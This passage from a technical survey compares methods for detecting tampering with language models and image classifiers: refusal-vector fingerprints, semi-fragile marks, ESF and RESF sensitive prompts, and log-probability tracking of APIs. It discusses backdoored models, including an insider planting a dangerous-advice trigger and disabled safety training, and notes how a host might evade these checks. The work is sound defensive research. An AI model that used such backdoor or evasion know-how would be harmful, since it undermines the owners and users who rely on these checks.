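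The error correction and the loose matching help an ownership check by discarding small differences between answers. An integrity checker needs those differences.

### A fingerprint in how models refuse

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged and use its safety training as the fingerprint. They run harmful and harmless prompts through it and record the internal signals at the last token of each prompt. In layer $\ell$, let $\mu_\ell^{(h)}$ be the average for the harmful prompts and $\mu_\ell^{(s)}$ the average for the harmless ones. The refusal vector is the direction from one to the other:

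$$r_\ell = \frac{\mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)}}{\lVert \mu_\ell^{(h)} - \mu_\ell^{(s)} \rVert_2}$$

The fingerprint is the average of these vectors over the middle layers. The checker compares two models by the cosine of the angle between their fingerprints, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

| Model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Quantised | 0.97–0.99 |
| LoRA add-on | 0.80–0.96 |
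| Fine-tuned | 0.68–0.93 |
| Merged with another model | 0.67–0.79 |
| Safety training broken | About 0.5 |
| Distilled (compared with four sibling models) | 0.53–0.63 |
| Pruned (compared with five sibling models) | 0.29–0.34 |
| Independently trained | Below 0.1 |

In the main test, the method matched all 76 derived models to the correct family out of six. Those models had been quantised, fine-tuned, merged or given a LoRA adapter, so the result does not cover pruning or distillation.

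The same paper reports a success rate of only 58.3% for Chain & Hash on 48 derived models. The two figures measure different things, because Xu and Sheng scored their own method by whether it picked the right family, but scored Chain & Hash by how often it drew out the secret answers. A claim that needs only two answers in ten could still succeed if four in ten were lost.

Computing a refusal vector requires white-box access, so an API customer cannot do it. Xu and Sheng outline a cryptographic proof that would let an owner publish a fingerprint without revealing the weights, but in their experiments they measure the vectors directly.

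An ownership check is for recognising related models, and Xu and Sheng suggest a similarity of 0.2 as the threshold. In the row for broken safety training, a model whose refusals someone has deliberately disabled scores about 0.5, so it passes comfortably. They argue that the drop in similarity could be a sign of safety tampering, but the distilled model scored about the same without any attack.

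### A backdoored copy and a compressed copy

Suppose a hospital approves a language model containing ten secret Chain & Hash answers. An insider then fine-tunes the model to give dangerous advice whenever a trigger phrase appears. Even if this training leaves each secret answer only a 50% chance of appearing, at least two of the ten will appear 98.9% of the time, which is enough for the ownership check to pass. That result is correct, because the backdoored model does derive from the hospital's, but it is not evidence that nobody has changed the model.

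An integrity check should detect the new weights. If the hospital had five sensitive inputs, each with an independent 60% chance of reacting to the new weights, at least one would react 99% of the time. For image classifiers, Yin and colleagues found that their fragile triggers reacted within the first epoch of fine-tuning.

The hospital can't get the same protection by making the ownership check stricter and requiring all ten answers, because the training has made those answers too likely for small changes to the model to show. Suppose that tampering lowers the probability of each answer from 99% to 97%. At a temperature of zero, the model would still give all ten answers and pass the check. With random sampling, the changed model would fail 26% of the time, but the unchanged one would also fail 10% of the time.

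Now suppose that nobody has attacked the model and the host has only quantised it to save memory. The ownership check passes again, but this time the integrity check raises an unwanted alarm. In tests on an image classifier, He and colleagues found that sensitive samples can raise an alarm even when a compressed model has kept nearly all its accuracy. This is not a false alarm in the table's sense, because the weights have changed. But an owner who doesn't mind quantisation now has to investigate an alarm that doesn't show whether the model is safe.

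### Semi-fragile marks

A semi-fragile mark should survive routine processing but break under malicious changes. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make test images (fingerprints, in the terms used here) for this purpose without altering the classifier. They treat fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation as accidental modification and try to detect malicious tampering such as backdoors.

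According to Gao and colleagues, the search for each image $x$ minimises a loss with two parts:

$$L = \ell\big(f(x), t\big) + \alpha\,\lVert z(x) - z(x_t) \rVert_2$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual classification loss for the label $t$, $z$ is the vector of logits, and $x_t$ is a natural image of class $t$. The second term makes the model respond to the test image much as it does to $x_t$. Natural images usually keep their labels when someone prunes or fine-tunes a model, so a larger $\alpha$ should make the test image more likely to keep its label too.

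Gao and colleagues say that the loss balances closeness to the boundary against resemblance to natural images. But neither part rewards closeness, since both can be low when the model is confident of $t$. How close the search gets to the boundary presumably depends on where it starts and when it stops. Gao and colleagues also object that it is hard to choose settings that separate benign from malicious changes in different situations.

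Yuan and colleagues report detecting malicious tampering with an accuracy of up to 100%, while tolerating accidental modifications with an accuracy above 75%. The 100% figure is the best case, and a tolerance near 75% could cause problems in practice. If it means that a quarter of harmlessly processed models raise an alarm, and 95 of every 100 changed models are harmless while 5 are malicious, the check would raise about 24 false alarms alongside the 5 genuine ones. If the figure is instead the share of test images that keep their labels, the owner could reduce false alarms by requiring several labels to change.

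In a companion paper, *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization* (2024), the same group also hides information in the test images to help locate the damage, and reports an average localisation accuracy of more than 99.42%. Gao and colleagues explain that this information consists of hashes of parts of the model, and that the images can't carry enough of it for precise localisation.

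Deciding which changes are harmless is harder. Yuan and colleagues count fine-tuning as harmless, but it is also a standard way to insert a backdoor, and the two procedures can be identical except for the training data. The size of the change doesn't distinguish them either, because a backdoor that needs only a few poisoned images may move the weights less than a full round of harmless training. A mark that ignores all small changes would miss such a backdoor.

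A semi-fragile mark could still work if backdoors tend to push a model's outputs in recognisable directions. The earlier experiments with fragile triggers provide some evidence for this, since poisoned data made the triggers' labels more uneven than clean data did. Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that their images can distinguish the particular attacks they tested from the routine changes they tested, but they don't establish a general boundary between harmless and malicious fine-tuning. An attacker who mixed a few poisoned examples into ordinary training data would be a much harder test. The experiments used image classifiers, so it is not yet known whether the approach works for language models.

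If an owner wants to allow only a few known changes, it is simpler to produce each permitted version, evaluate it, and make a separate fragile fingerprint for it. The served model passes if it matches any version on the list. A quantised copy then passes because the owner has already approved it, so there is no need to infer from a test whether the change was harmless. This works for two or three standard compressed formats, but not if every host processes the model in its own way.

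### Running both checks

An ownership check adds most when an integrity check has failed, because it helps to explain the failure.

| | Integrity check passes | Integrity check fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ownership check passes** | The answers are consistent with the reference model | The served model probably derives from the reference model, but someone has changed it |
| **Ownership check fails** | The results conflict, so the host may be treating some queries differently | The host may have substituted another model, or changed the original too heavily to recognise |

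If both checks fail, the owner can ask the host which model it is running. If only the integrity check fails, the owner should look for fine-tuning, compression or an outdated version, since an earlier release of the same model may also pass the ownership check. Even with both results, the owner can't tell a backdoor from a harmless update without examining the model's behaviour or obtaining the weights.

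The conflicting result in the lower left is also useful, because an unchanged model should pass both checks, apart from the occasional unlucky sample. The host might be filtering out the ownership check's prompts, which is easy if they consist of random tokens, or it might be recognising the sensitive inputs and sending only those to the reference model.

An owner who wants both checks should embed the ownership fingerprint first, because embedding it changes the weights, then evaluate the result, and only then compute the fragile fingerprint. If each host receives a copy with its own secret answers, as Nasery and colleagues propose for tracing leaks, each copy is a separate reference model and needs its own fragile fingerprint.

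## Sensitive prompts for language models, made with access to the weights

Fragile fingerprints are harder to make for language models than for image classifiers, even with access to all the weights. The classifier methods check whether the model returns a stored label. With random sampling, an unchanged language model can fail that check, and how often it fails depends on the host's settings. In *DistDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how much changing only the temperature shifted the responses of 41 models. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 shifted them slightly more, on average, than switching to another model of the same family.

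Sensitive prompts are also harder to search for than sensitive images. A pixel value can change by a small amount, but a prompt is a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000 entries. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. A gradient search can adjust those numbers, but the result usually doesn't match any real token, so nobody can send it as a prompt through an API.

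Differentiating twice, which already made sensitive samples slow to compute for image classifiers, is also a problem for language models. Bai and colleagues timed the computation while developing ESF, the language-model method mentioned at the start. For Llama-3-8B, which has eight billion weights, one prompt took about 17 minutes and 105 GB of memory on two Nvidia H20 GPUs.

### ESF and the length of the last signal

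ESF replaces the double differentiation with something much cheaper. As before, let $h$ be the signals that reach the last layer, here when the model is about to choose a token. The logits are $z = W_L h + b$, where $W_L$ holds that layer's weights and $b$ its offsets. Each weight in the row for a token multiplies one entry of $h$, so the gradient of that token's logit with respect to its row is simply $h$. Adding up over a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens gives

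$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial z}{\partial W_L} \right\rVert_F = \sqrt{|V|}\;\lVert h \rVert_2$$

The owner can therefore maximise the length of $h$, which needs only one round of differentiation. For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the time per prompt to about 5 minutes and memory use to 66 GB.

The formula covers only the last layer. Bai and colleagues argue that making one layer more sensitive makes the others more sensitive too, because the ratio between any two layers' sensitivities stays within fixed limits. But those limits compound from layer to layer, so the range they allow can become very wide. If one layer can be anywhere from a tenth to ten times as sensitive as another, its sensitivity may fall even when the other's doubles. The proof also assumes that no weight matrix turns a non-zero signal into zero. Any matrix that maps a longer list of numbers to a shorter one does this to some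 signals, and language models have many such matrices. An experiment on Qwen-2.5-0.5B supports the claim better than the proof does. As the search raised the last layer's sensitivity, the whole network's sensitivity followed the same trend.

ESF's objective also omits a factor that mattered for classifiers, whose last-layer sensitivity was $\lVert h \rVert^2$ multiplied by a term that is large when the probability is spread over several classes. ESF keeps only the length of $h$, because it measures changes in the logits rather than in the probabilities. A prompt can have a long $h$ and a next token with a probability of 99.99%, and a small change in the logits would then hardly ever change the answer.

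Many language models also rescale the signal just before the last layer, which fixes its length except for a learned multiplier on each entry. This removes any extra length found by a search that measures the signal before the rescaling. If the search measures the signal afterwards, it can only shift the signal towards the entries with the largest multipliers.

The shortcut makes the prompts somewhat less sensitive. Bai and colleagues trained a backdoor into the last three layers of each model and compared ESF prompts with prompts optimised using the full gradient. On Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a single ESF prompt detected the change in 47.6% of tests and a full-gradient prompt in 62.2%. On Llama-3-8B, the rates were 95.8% and 98.0%. With five prompts, the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points.

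### A list of allowed tokens

To handle random sampling, the owner runs each finished prompt through the reference model and records the 50 most probable tokens at a chosen position, normally the first token of the answer. The checker sends the prompt once and raises an alarm if the returned token is not on the list. If the checker uses several prompts, one alarm is enough to flag the model as changed.

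Changing the temperature doesn't alter which 50 tokens are the most probable. An honest host that samples only from its top 50 should therefore pass at any temperature, apart from numerical noise. (Hosts that sample more widely can cause false alarms.)

However, the test doesn't detect changes in the probabilities of tokens that stay on the list. Suppose the reference model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" 10%, and tampering reverses these probabilities. Both tokens are still on the list, so ESF never raises an alarm.

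The test raises an alarm only if the served model picks a token that the reference model ranked below fiftieth. A single prompt was enough to detect full fine-tuning of Qwen-2.5-0.5B in 95.2% of tests, so on most of these prompts nearly all the probability must have moved to tokens outside the reference model's top fifty. That is a large shift for one pass through 5,000 training examples. It suggests that the optimised prompts, which read as gibberish, make the model's answers unusually unstable.

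The owner can also record lists for later tokens. With lists for the first three tokens instead of only the first, a single prompt's detection rate for the backdoor in the last three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B rose from 47.6% to 62.4%. A later token is slightly less useful on its own. Its list has to be longer, because the tokens before it can vary and the test doesn't take them into account.

### Choosing prompts that are far apart

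From 2,500 candidates, Bai and colleagues kept the 500 most sensitive. For a check with several prompts, they pick one at random and then repeatedly add the prompt whose $h$ is farthest from those already chosen:

$$s^* = \arg\max_{s \notin C} \; \min_{c \in C} \; \lVert h(s) - h(c) \rVert_2$$

where $C$ is the set chosen so far. This works noticeably better than picking at random. Two random prompts detected the last-three-layer backdoor on Qwen-2.5-0.5B in 61.6% of tests, and two prompts chosen for distance detected it in 88.2%. If two prompts failed independently, a single-prompt rate of 47.6% would give 72.5%. Random pairs thus tend to miss the same tampered models, while distant pairs tend to make up for each other's misses.

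Bai and colleagues' proof of this rule doesn't work. They use a bound showing that very long $h$ vectors are rare to conclude that at least one will be long. A simpler explanation is that prompts with different $h$ have different blind directions in the last layer. Distance is only a rough guide to this, because two $h$ vectors that point the same way can be far apart if one is twice as long, yet they share all their last-layer blind directions. Comparing angles might work better.

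### Random changes and trained ones

ESF's theory assumes that the weight change $\Delta w$ is random and favours no direction:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta w] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\Delta w\,\Delta w^{\top}] = \frac{\rho^2}{s}\, I$$

Here $s$ is the number of weights, $\rho$ the typical length of the change and $I$ the identity matrix. As with classifiers, the output for a prompt with a larger gradient then changes more on average. In their appendix, Bai and colleagues write the inequality as if it held for every change, but it can't, because some changes lie in blind directions.

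Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) is a good test of the assumption. It adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to the original matrix, so a signal $u$ produces an extra output of $B(Au)$. With rank 16 and 4,096 inputs, the update has no effect on signals in a space of 4,080 dimensions. If the other 16 directions were random, the model's output on a prompt would still change as much on average as under a full-rank update of the same size, because the low-rank update is correspondingly stronger in the directions it affects.

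But training builds the update largely from the signals that the training examples send through the matrix, not from random directions, so the output for a prompt with very different signals may hardly change. In these tests the training examples were ordinary instructions and the prompts were gibberish. The theory can't predict how much their signals overlap, so the evidence that ESF detects LoRA changes has to come from measurements.

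Bai and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 5,000 examples from the Alpaca instruction dataset, and compressed the same models to 8 and 4 bits. The table shows the detection rate (%) for one prompt and one query.

| Change | Qwen-2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 95.2 | 98.2 | 97.8 | 72.0 | 100 |
| LoRA | 69.4 | 65.6 | 56.2 | 64.2 | 80.0 |
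| Last three layers | 45.6 | 81.4 | 71.0 | 55.4 | 95.2 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 81.2 | 70.8 | 73.0 | 55.6 | 71.2 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 63.2 | 66.2 | 43.4 | 49.6 | 53.6 |

LoRA is harder to detect than full fine-tuning on every model, though not always harder than training only the last three layers. The lowest detection rate was 43.4%, for 8-bit quantisation of Qwen-2.5-7B. With five prompts, that rate rose to 99.4%, and no rate was below 99.2%.

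Adding a trigger to a tenth of the training examples made no consistent difference, as one would expect of an integrity check.

They also tried replacing each model with each of the others. A single prompt detected a replacement from another family in at least 99.8% of tests. Detection was less reliable within a family. For example, a prompt made for Qwen-2.5-0.5B did not detect a switch to Qwen-2.5-7B, a model 14 times as large, in a third of tests. Five prompts together detected each replacement in at least 99.8% of tests.

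Making a full pool of 2,500 candidate prompts for Llama-3-8B, one after another at 5 minutes each, would take the two GPUs almost nine days. An owner who updates the model often would probably settle for a smaller pool.

### RESF: from likelihood ratios to entropy

RESF, from largely the same group, came out a few months after ESF and can detect changes within the list of likely tokens. Hu and colleagues treat the check as a statistical test. For one prompt, let $p_y$ be the reference model's probability for token $y$ and $p'_y$ the tampered model's. The best way to tell the two models apart from a returned token is to look at the ratio of these probabilities. The average of its logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

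$$D(p \,\Vert\, p') = \sum_y p_y \log\frac{p_y}{p'_y}$$

This measures how much evidence each query gives. At 0.1 nats per query, 30 queries give about 3 nats, so the answers are roughly 20 times as likely under one model as under the other.

The owner doesn't know $p'$, but can expand the divergence for a small weight change $\Delta w$. The constant term is zero, since identical models have no divergence. The first-order term also vanishes, because probabilities always add up to one and any gain for one token is a loss for others. The leading term is

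$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^{\top} F\,\Delta w, \qquad F = \sum_y p_y\,(\nabla \log p_y)(\nabla \log p_y)^{\top}$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the answers respond to each direction of weight change. For a random change of length $\rho$, the average divergence is $\rho^2\,\mathrm{tr}(F)/2s$. So RESF, like ESF, rests on the assumption that tampering has no preferred direction. The trace of $F$ is

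$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \sum_y \frac{\lVert \nabla p_y \rVert^2}{p_y}$$

This is the classifier sensitivity $S(x)$ from earlier, except that each term is divided by the token's probability. The same change in probability therefore counts for more when the token is unlikely. This makes sense because a rare token that suddenly appears often is strong evidence that the weights have changed.

Computing the trace exactly takes a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary. Hu and colleagues instead use one gradient, that of the entropy $H = -\sum_y p_y \log p_y$. They show that

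$$\mathrm{tr}(F) \ge \frac{\lVert \nabla H \rVert^2}{(\log |V|)^2}$$

so a prompt with a large entropy gradient must also have a fairly large trace. (Their proof assumes that $|1+\log p_y|$ never exceeds $\log|V|$, which is false for very unlikely tokens, but the inequality itself holds for vocabularies of realistic size.) The search then maximises

$$J = \lVert \nabla H \rVert - \lambda H$$

The penalty $\lambda H$ favours prompts on which the reference model is fairly sure of its answer, so that random sampling causes less variation.

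### Why RESF avoids ties

A prompt can have a large trace and no entropy gradient. The clearest case is an exact tie, which the boundary methods for classifiers look for. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, entropy is at its peak, and a small shift in the probabilities barely changes it. The next table shows this for a model with two possible tokens, where the gradient of the difference between their logits has length 1.

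| Leading token's probability | Entropy $H$ | Entropy gradient | Trace of $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The entropy gradient is largest when the leading token has a probability of about 0.82, and the penalty pushes the best probability higher. RESF therefore looks for prompts where one token is clearly the most likely and its lead is sensitive to the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the Fisher information but concludes that, when the temperature is low, the best prompts are those where the most likely tokens are tied.

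The penalty improved detection as well as stability. On Qwen2.5-0.5B with a backdoor added by LoRA, a single prompt made with the full objective detected the change in 42.3% of tests. The rate was 28.6% without the penalty and 16.1% with only the penalty.

RESF searches for a prompt in two stages. It starts with 20 random tokens and adjusts their embeddings for 500 steps, without requiring the results to match real tokens. It then runs 200 steps of Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that swaps tokens guided by gradients, to turn the result into a real prompt that keeps as much of the sensitivity as possible. Bai and colleagues don't describe how ESF converts embeddings into tokens, which makes ESF harder to reproduce.

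The entropy gradient avoids the sum over the vocabulary, but the search still has to differentiate twice, although Hu and colleagues present the gradient as a way to avoid second-order calculations. The search can also handle only one prompt at a time. Making 100 prompts for a 7B model took about 8 hours on two H20 GPUs, or nearly 5 minutes per prompt. ESF took about two and a half minutes per prompt for Qwen-2.5-7B.

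### Unexpected tokens and impossible temperatures

A RESF check sends the same prompt up to 100 times and applies two tests to the answers. Beforehand, the owner records the reference model's next-token probabilities at a temperature near the top of the normal range. In their experiments, Hu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and kept every token with a probability above 1%.

Rule E raises an alarm if a token outside the recorded list turns up too early. If the reference model gives such tokens a total probability of $p_{\text{out}}$, and the owner accepts a false-alarm risk of $\alpha$, the rule applies to the first

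$$N_E = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\alpha)}{\log(1-p_{\text{out}})} \right\rceil$$

queries. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $p_{\text{out}} = 0.1\%$, that is 11 queries. With $p_{\text{out}} = 0.01\%$, the rule covers all 100. This may be why the entropy penalty improves detection, since a confident model leaves less probability outside the list and the rule stays active for longer.

Rule P looks at how often each recorded token appears. Changing the temperature turns the recorded probabilities $p_i$ into

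$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ is the recorded temperature divided by the host's. Suppose that three tokens have recorded probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the host halves the temperature, $\beta$ is 2 and they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The order can't change, and once one ratio is known the others follow.

Now suppose that 100 queries return these tokens 80, 5 and 15 times. The checker first finds the $\beta$ that fits best, which is about 1.3 and predicts 66.5, 27.0 and 6.5. Pearson's chi-squared statistic measures the mismatch by adding up the squared differences, each divided by the predicted count:

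$$\chi^2 = \frac{(80-66.5)^2}{66.5} + \frac{(5-27.0)^2}{27.0} + \frac{(15-6.5)^2}{6.5} \approx 32$$

No temperature explains these counts, so the checker concludes that the weights have changed. The threshold of 14.5 is high because the checker repeats the test after every query from the 30th to the 100th, and RESF divides the permitted 5% risk among those 71 tests.

Fitting the temperature also hides some changes. If the list has only two tokens, any increase in the leading token's probability relative to the other looks the same as a lower temperature, so Rule P can't detect it. This could be common, because the search favours confident answers, which leave few tokens above the 1% cut-off.

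### What RESF detected

Hu and colleagues used almost the same models and kinds of tampering as Bai and colleagues. The next table compares the reported detection rates, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B. The fine-tuning used clean data.

| Change | ESF, 1 prompt | RESF, 1 prompt | ESF, 5 prompts | RESF, 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 97.8 | 80.3 | 100 | 100 |
| LoRA | 56.2 | 37.1 | 100 | 98.1 |
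| Last three layers | 71.0 | 72.7 | 100 | 99.99 |
| 4-bit quantisation | 73.0 | 80.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 43.4 | 72.7 | 99.4 | 99.99 |

ESF sends each prompt once and RESF sends it up to 100 times, so five prompts take 5 queries with ESF and up to 500 with RESF. Given the extra queries, RESF's results against LoRA are disappointing. RESF did better than ESF on 8-bit quantisation here, which would make sense if rounding mostly shuffles probabilities within the list, but ESF had the higher rate on Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3-8B. These comparisons are not very reliable, because the two papers made their tampered models separately and the RESF paper doesn't include ESF among its baselines.

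The baselines it does include are weak. Unoptimised prompts with the RESF test detected the LoRA backdoor on Qwen2.5-0.5B in 14.2% of tests, so optimising the prompts roughly tripled the rate. Adapted versions of the original sensitive-sample method and PublicCheck, which treat the top token as a class label, detected it in about 12%. According to Hu and colleagues, these methods flag unchanged models too often because sampling keeps changing the token. But a method that flags too many unchanged models should also flag many tampered ones, so the low detection rates are hard to interpret.

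RESF can detect an attack very early. After ten steps of training on poisoned data, one prompt detected the change in 37.7% of tests, and five prompts detected it in 98.8%. RESF also works fairly well when the guess about the temperature is wrong. At a temperature of 0.1, where the model almost always gives its most probable answer, five prompts still detected more than 84% of the backdoors.

### How five prompts reach 98.8%

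Clean LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B gives similar numbers, with a detection rate of 37.9% for one prompt and 98.8% for five. Hu and colleagues chose the five at random. If the prompts react independently and one alarm is enough, the rate for five should be

$$1 - (1-0.379)^5 \approx 91\%$$

It would take nine or ten such prompts to reach 98.8%. Requiring more than one alarm would lower the rate. ESF can exceed the figure for independent prompts because it selects prompts that complement each other, but Hu and colleagues don't describe any such selection for RESF.

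The false-positive rate falls when RESF goes from one prompt to five. It would rise if an alarm on any one prompt counted as a detection, so the figures must come from some other rule, perhaps one that pools the evidence from all five prompts before deciding. The appendix gives the algorithm for a single prompt and doesn't say how to combine several. Until someone publishes that rule, 91% is a more cautious estimate for five prompts in this test, and even that assumes the prompts don't share blind directions.

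The single-prompt rates are also less precise than their two decimal places suggest. Several of the rates for Qwen2.5-0.5B, including the 37.88%, are multiples of 1/66, which would fit a test of 66 prompts rather than the 100 that Hu and colleagues describe. With 66 prompts, the standard error of the 37.88% rate is about 6 percentage points.

### Two guarantees that fail

Hu and colleagues also offer a guarantee of stability, stating that the reference model will output something other than its most probable token with probability at most $H/\log|V|$. This bound can't be right. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy $H$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. With a vocabulary size $|V|$ of 150,000, the bound is about 0.06, but the true probability is 0.5.

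The mistake is in what the proof takes to be the worst case. It assumes that the remaining probability is spread evenly over all the other tokens. For a given entropy, that is the best case, because an even spread creates a lot of entropy from very little probability. A correct bound is easy to derive. Entropy is the average of $-\log p_y$, and no token has a higher probability than the favourite's $p^*$, so $H \ge -\log p^*$ and

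$$1 - p^* \le 1 - e^{-H}$$

For the two tied tokens this gives exactly 0.5. To guarantee that a different token appears no more than 1% of the time, the owner needs an entropy of about 0.01, much lower than the 0.12 that the printed formula would allow.

The other guarantee is that any sufficiently large change to the weights, within a certain range, will make the favourite token less likely by at least a stated amount. This holds only for changes that point roughly against the token's gradient. A change in the opposite direction makes the token more likely.

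Neither error invalidates the measured detection rates, because RESF's alarms come from Rules E and P, which don't use these formulas. But without the guarantees, there is no proof that a sensitive prompt will expose a particular change, so the evidence for RESF is experimental.

### Beyond eight billion weights

All five models in both sets of experiments had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, and there seem to be no published tests of ESF or RESF on anything larger. The results don't show a trend that could be extrapolated to larger models. For 8-bit quantisation, ESF's single-prompt rate was lower on the larger model in both the Qwen and Llama families, while RESF's was higher on the larger Qwen and lower on the larger Llama. Memory would also become a problem, since ESF would need more than 500 GB for a model with 70 billion weights if its requirement keeps growing at the same pace.

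Mixture-of-experts models, which also appear to be untested, pose a different difficulty. They split some layers into many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. Suppose the final layer has 128 experts and each token uses eight. In that layer, only the signal at the prompt's last position affects the first token of the answer, so one prompt reaches eight experts and five prompts reach at most 40. Someone could therefore alter the other 88 without changing the first token of any of the five answers. The owner could choose prompts that cover more experts, as He and colleagues chose images to cover more neurons, or check more tokens of each answer.

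He, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out that RESF becomes unreliable when the checker misjudges the service's temperature. Their method, Latent Visual Sensitive Fingerprinting, is a successor to RESF that looks for inputs on which the top $k$ tokens are equally likely and much more likely than the rest. Equal probabilities stay equal at any temperature above zero, so the checker doesn't need to estimate the temperature. In practice the ties are only approximate, and a very low temperature would magnify small gaps between the logits.

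The method is for models that accept images as well as text. It keeps a natural question fixed and optimises the picture, which avoids having to optimise discrete tokens. He and Chai's group report consistently high detection rates on four such models and observed no false positives. They argue that the same principles apply to text-only models, but report no experiments on them.

Someone who holds the reference weights can also check a model without optimised prompts. *DiFR* (2025) describes a check in which the user sends ordinary prompts at temperature zero and replays them on a trusted copy of the model. Within 300 output tokens, this check separated 4-bit models from unmodified ones almost perfectly. It requires the user to run the reference model, whereas an ESF or RESF check needs only the stored prompts and the recorded tokens or probabilities.

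## Detecting changes in a language-model API from its outputs alone

ESF and RESF require the reference model's weights, which most API customers don't have and, for a closed model, can't get. Customers can still compare a service's current answers with a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines what a passed check means.

The easiest baseline is the same service's answers from an earlier date. If the new answers differ, something has changed since then. If they match, the service is probably doing what it did before, but it may already have differed from what the customer is paying for.

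A customer can also compare the service with another one they trust, usually the developer's own API. This can expose a dishonest reseller on the first day, but not a change that the developer has made to both services. If the weights are public, the customer can run a local copy as the baseline. Only the local copy tests whether the service matches a particular approved version.

All of these comparisons also detect changes that leave the weights alone. On three occasions in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of xAI's chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. A customer would want to know about such a change, but couldn't tell from an alarm whether the prompt or the weights had changed.

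### Tracking log-probabilities

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These are the natural logarithms of the probabilities at a temperature of 1, so random sampling doesn't affect them. A checker still can't simply test whether two lists are equal, because the values fluctuate slightly between identical requests.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, treat each list as a noisy measurement and compare averages. The checker sends the letter "x", asks for a single token of output, and repeats this $N$ times on each of two occasions. Let $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ be the average log-probabilities of token $i$ on the two occasions, and $n$ the number of different tokens that appeared in any list. The statistic is

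$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)} \right|$$

If a token is missing from one of the lists, the checker uses the lowest value in that list, since the token's true value can't be higher.

Suppose three tokens average −0.52, −1.31 and −2.80 in June, and −0.49, −1.36 and −2.86 in July. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.06, so their mean, $S$, is about 0.047. To test whether this is more than noise, the checker pools the replies from both months, splits them at random into two groups of $N$, and recalculates $S$. The checker repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of splits for which $S$ is at least 0.047. If 3 splits in 1,000 meet that threshold, the p-value is 0.003.

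This permutation test assumes that replies from an unchanged model are interchangeable, but it assumes nothing about how the noise is distributed. Interchangeability may fail on a live service if all of one day's requests went to a different group of machines from the next day's.

### The TinyChange benchmark

Chauvin's group built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. It makes 58 altered versions of a model. Ten come from full fine-tuning, with between 1 and 512 training steps, each on one conversation, and ten from LoRA fine-tuning over the same range. Another 22 have between about 0.1% and all of their weights set to zero, either the smallest weights or random ones. The last 16 have random noise of various sizes added to every weight.

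The group applied the benchmark to five open models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a test on an altered model gives a higher statistic than a test on the unchanged one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1.

| Method | What it compares | AUC | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
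| Algebra quiz | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking and the quiz have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in cost is more certain than the difference in accuracy. The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. Each test in the benchmark used ten replies from each model, so a customer on that budget would need ten hours to collect ten new replies.

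The methods differed more in their sensitivity to small changes. To reach an AUC of 0.9, log-probability tracking needed about 0.1% of the weights to be removed, the quiz about 6%, and Model Equality Testing half. According to Chauvin and colleagues, log-probability tracking can reliably detect a single step of full fine-tuning.

The choice of prompt hardly mattered. A 33-token prompt gave an AUC only about one percentage point higher than the prompt "x" did. Chauvin and colleagues reason that fine-tuning and quantisation usually change all the weights, so the effect should appear on almost any prompt.

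LoRA fine-tuning was hard for every method to detect. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, 256 LoRA steps moved the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. TinyChange uses the same low learning rate, $10^{-6}$, for both. People often train LoRA add-ons at much higher rates, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect than these results suggest.

### Four months of commercial APIs

Chauvin and colleagues then sent "x" every hour to 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months in 2025. (An endpoint is one provider's service for one model.) They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints from seven of the providers.

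They didn't know when any endpoint had changed, so they set a strict threshold. They compared each run of 24 replies with the next 24 and flagged a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. When $S$ is 1.0, the probability of a typical listed token has changed by a factor of about 2.7. A single step of fine-tuning would normally produce an $S$ far below 1.0, so the study provides little evidence about how often providers make small changes. For the same reason, the lack of alarms on OpenAI's 19 endpoints doesn't show that those models stayed the same.

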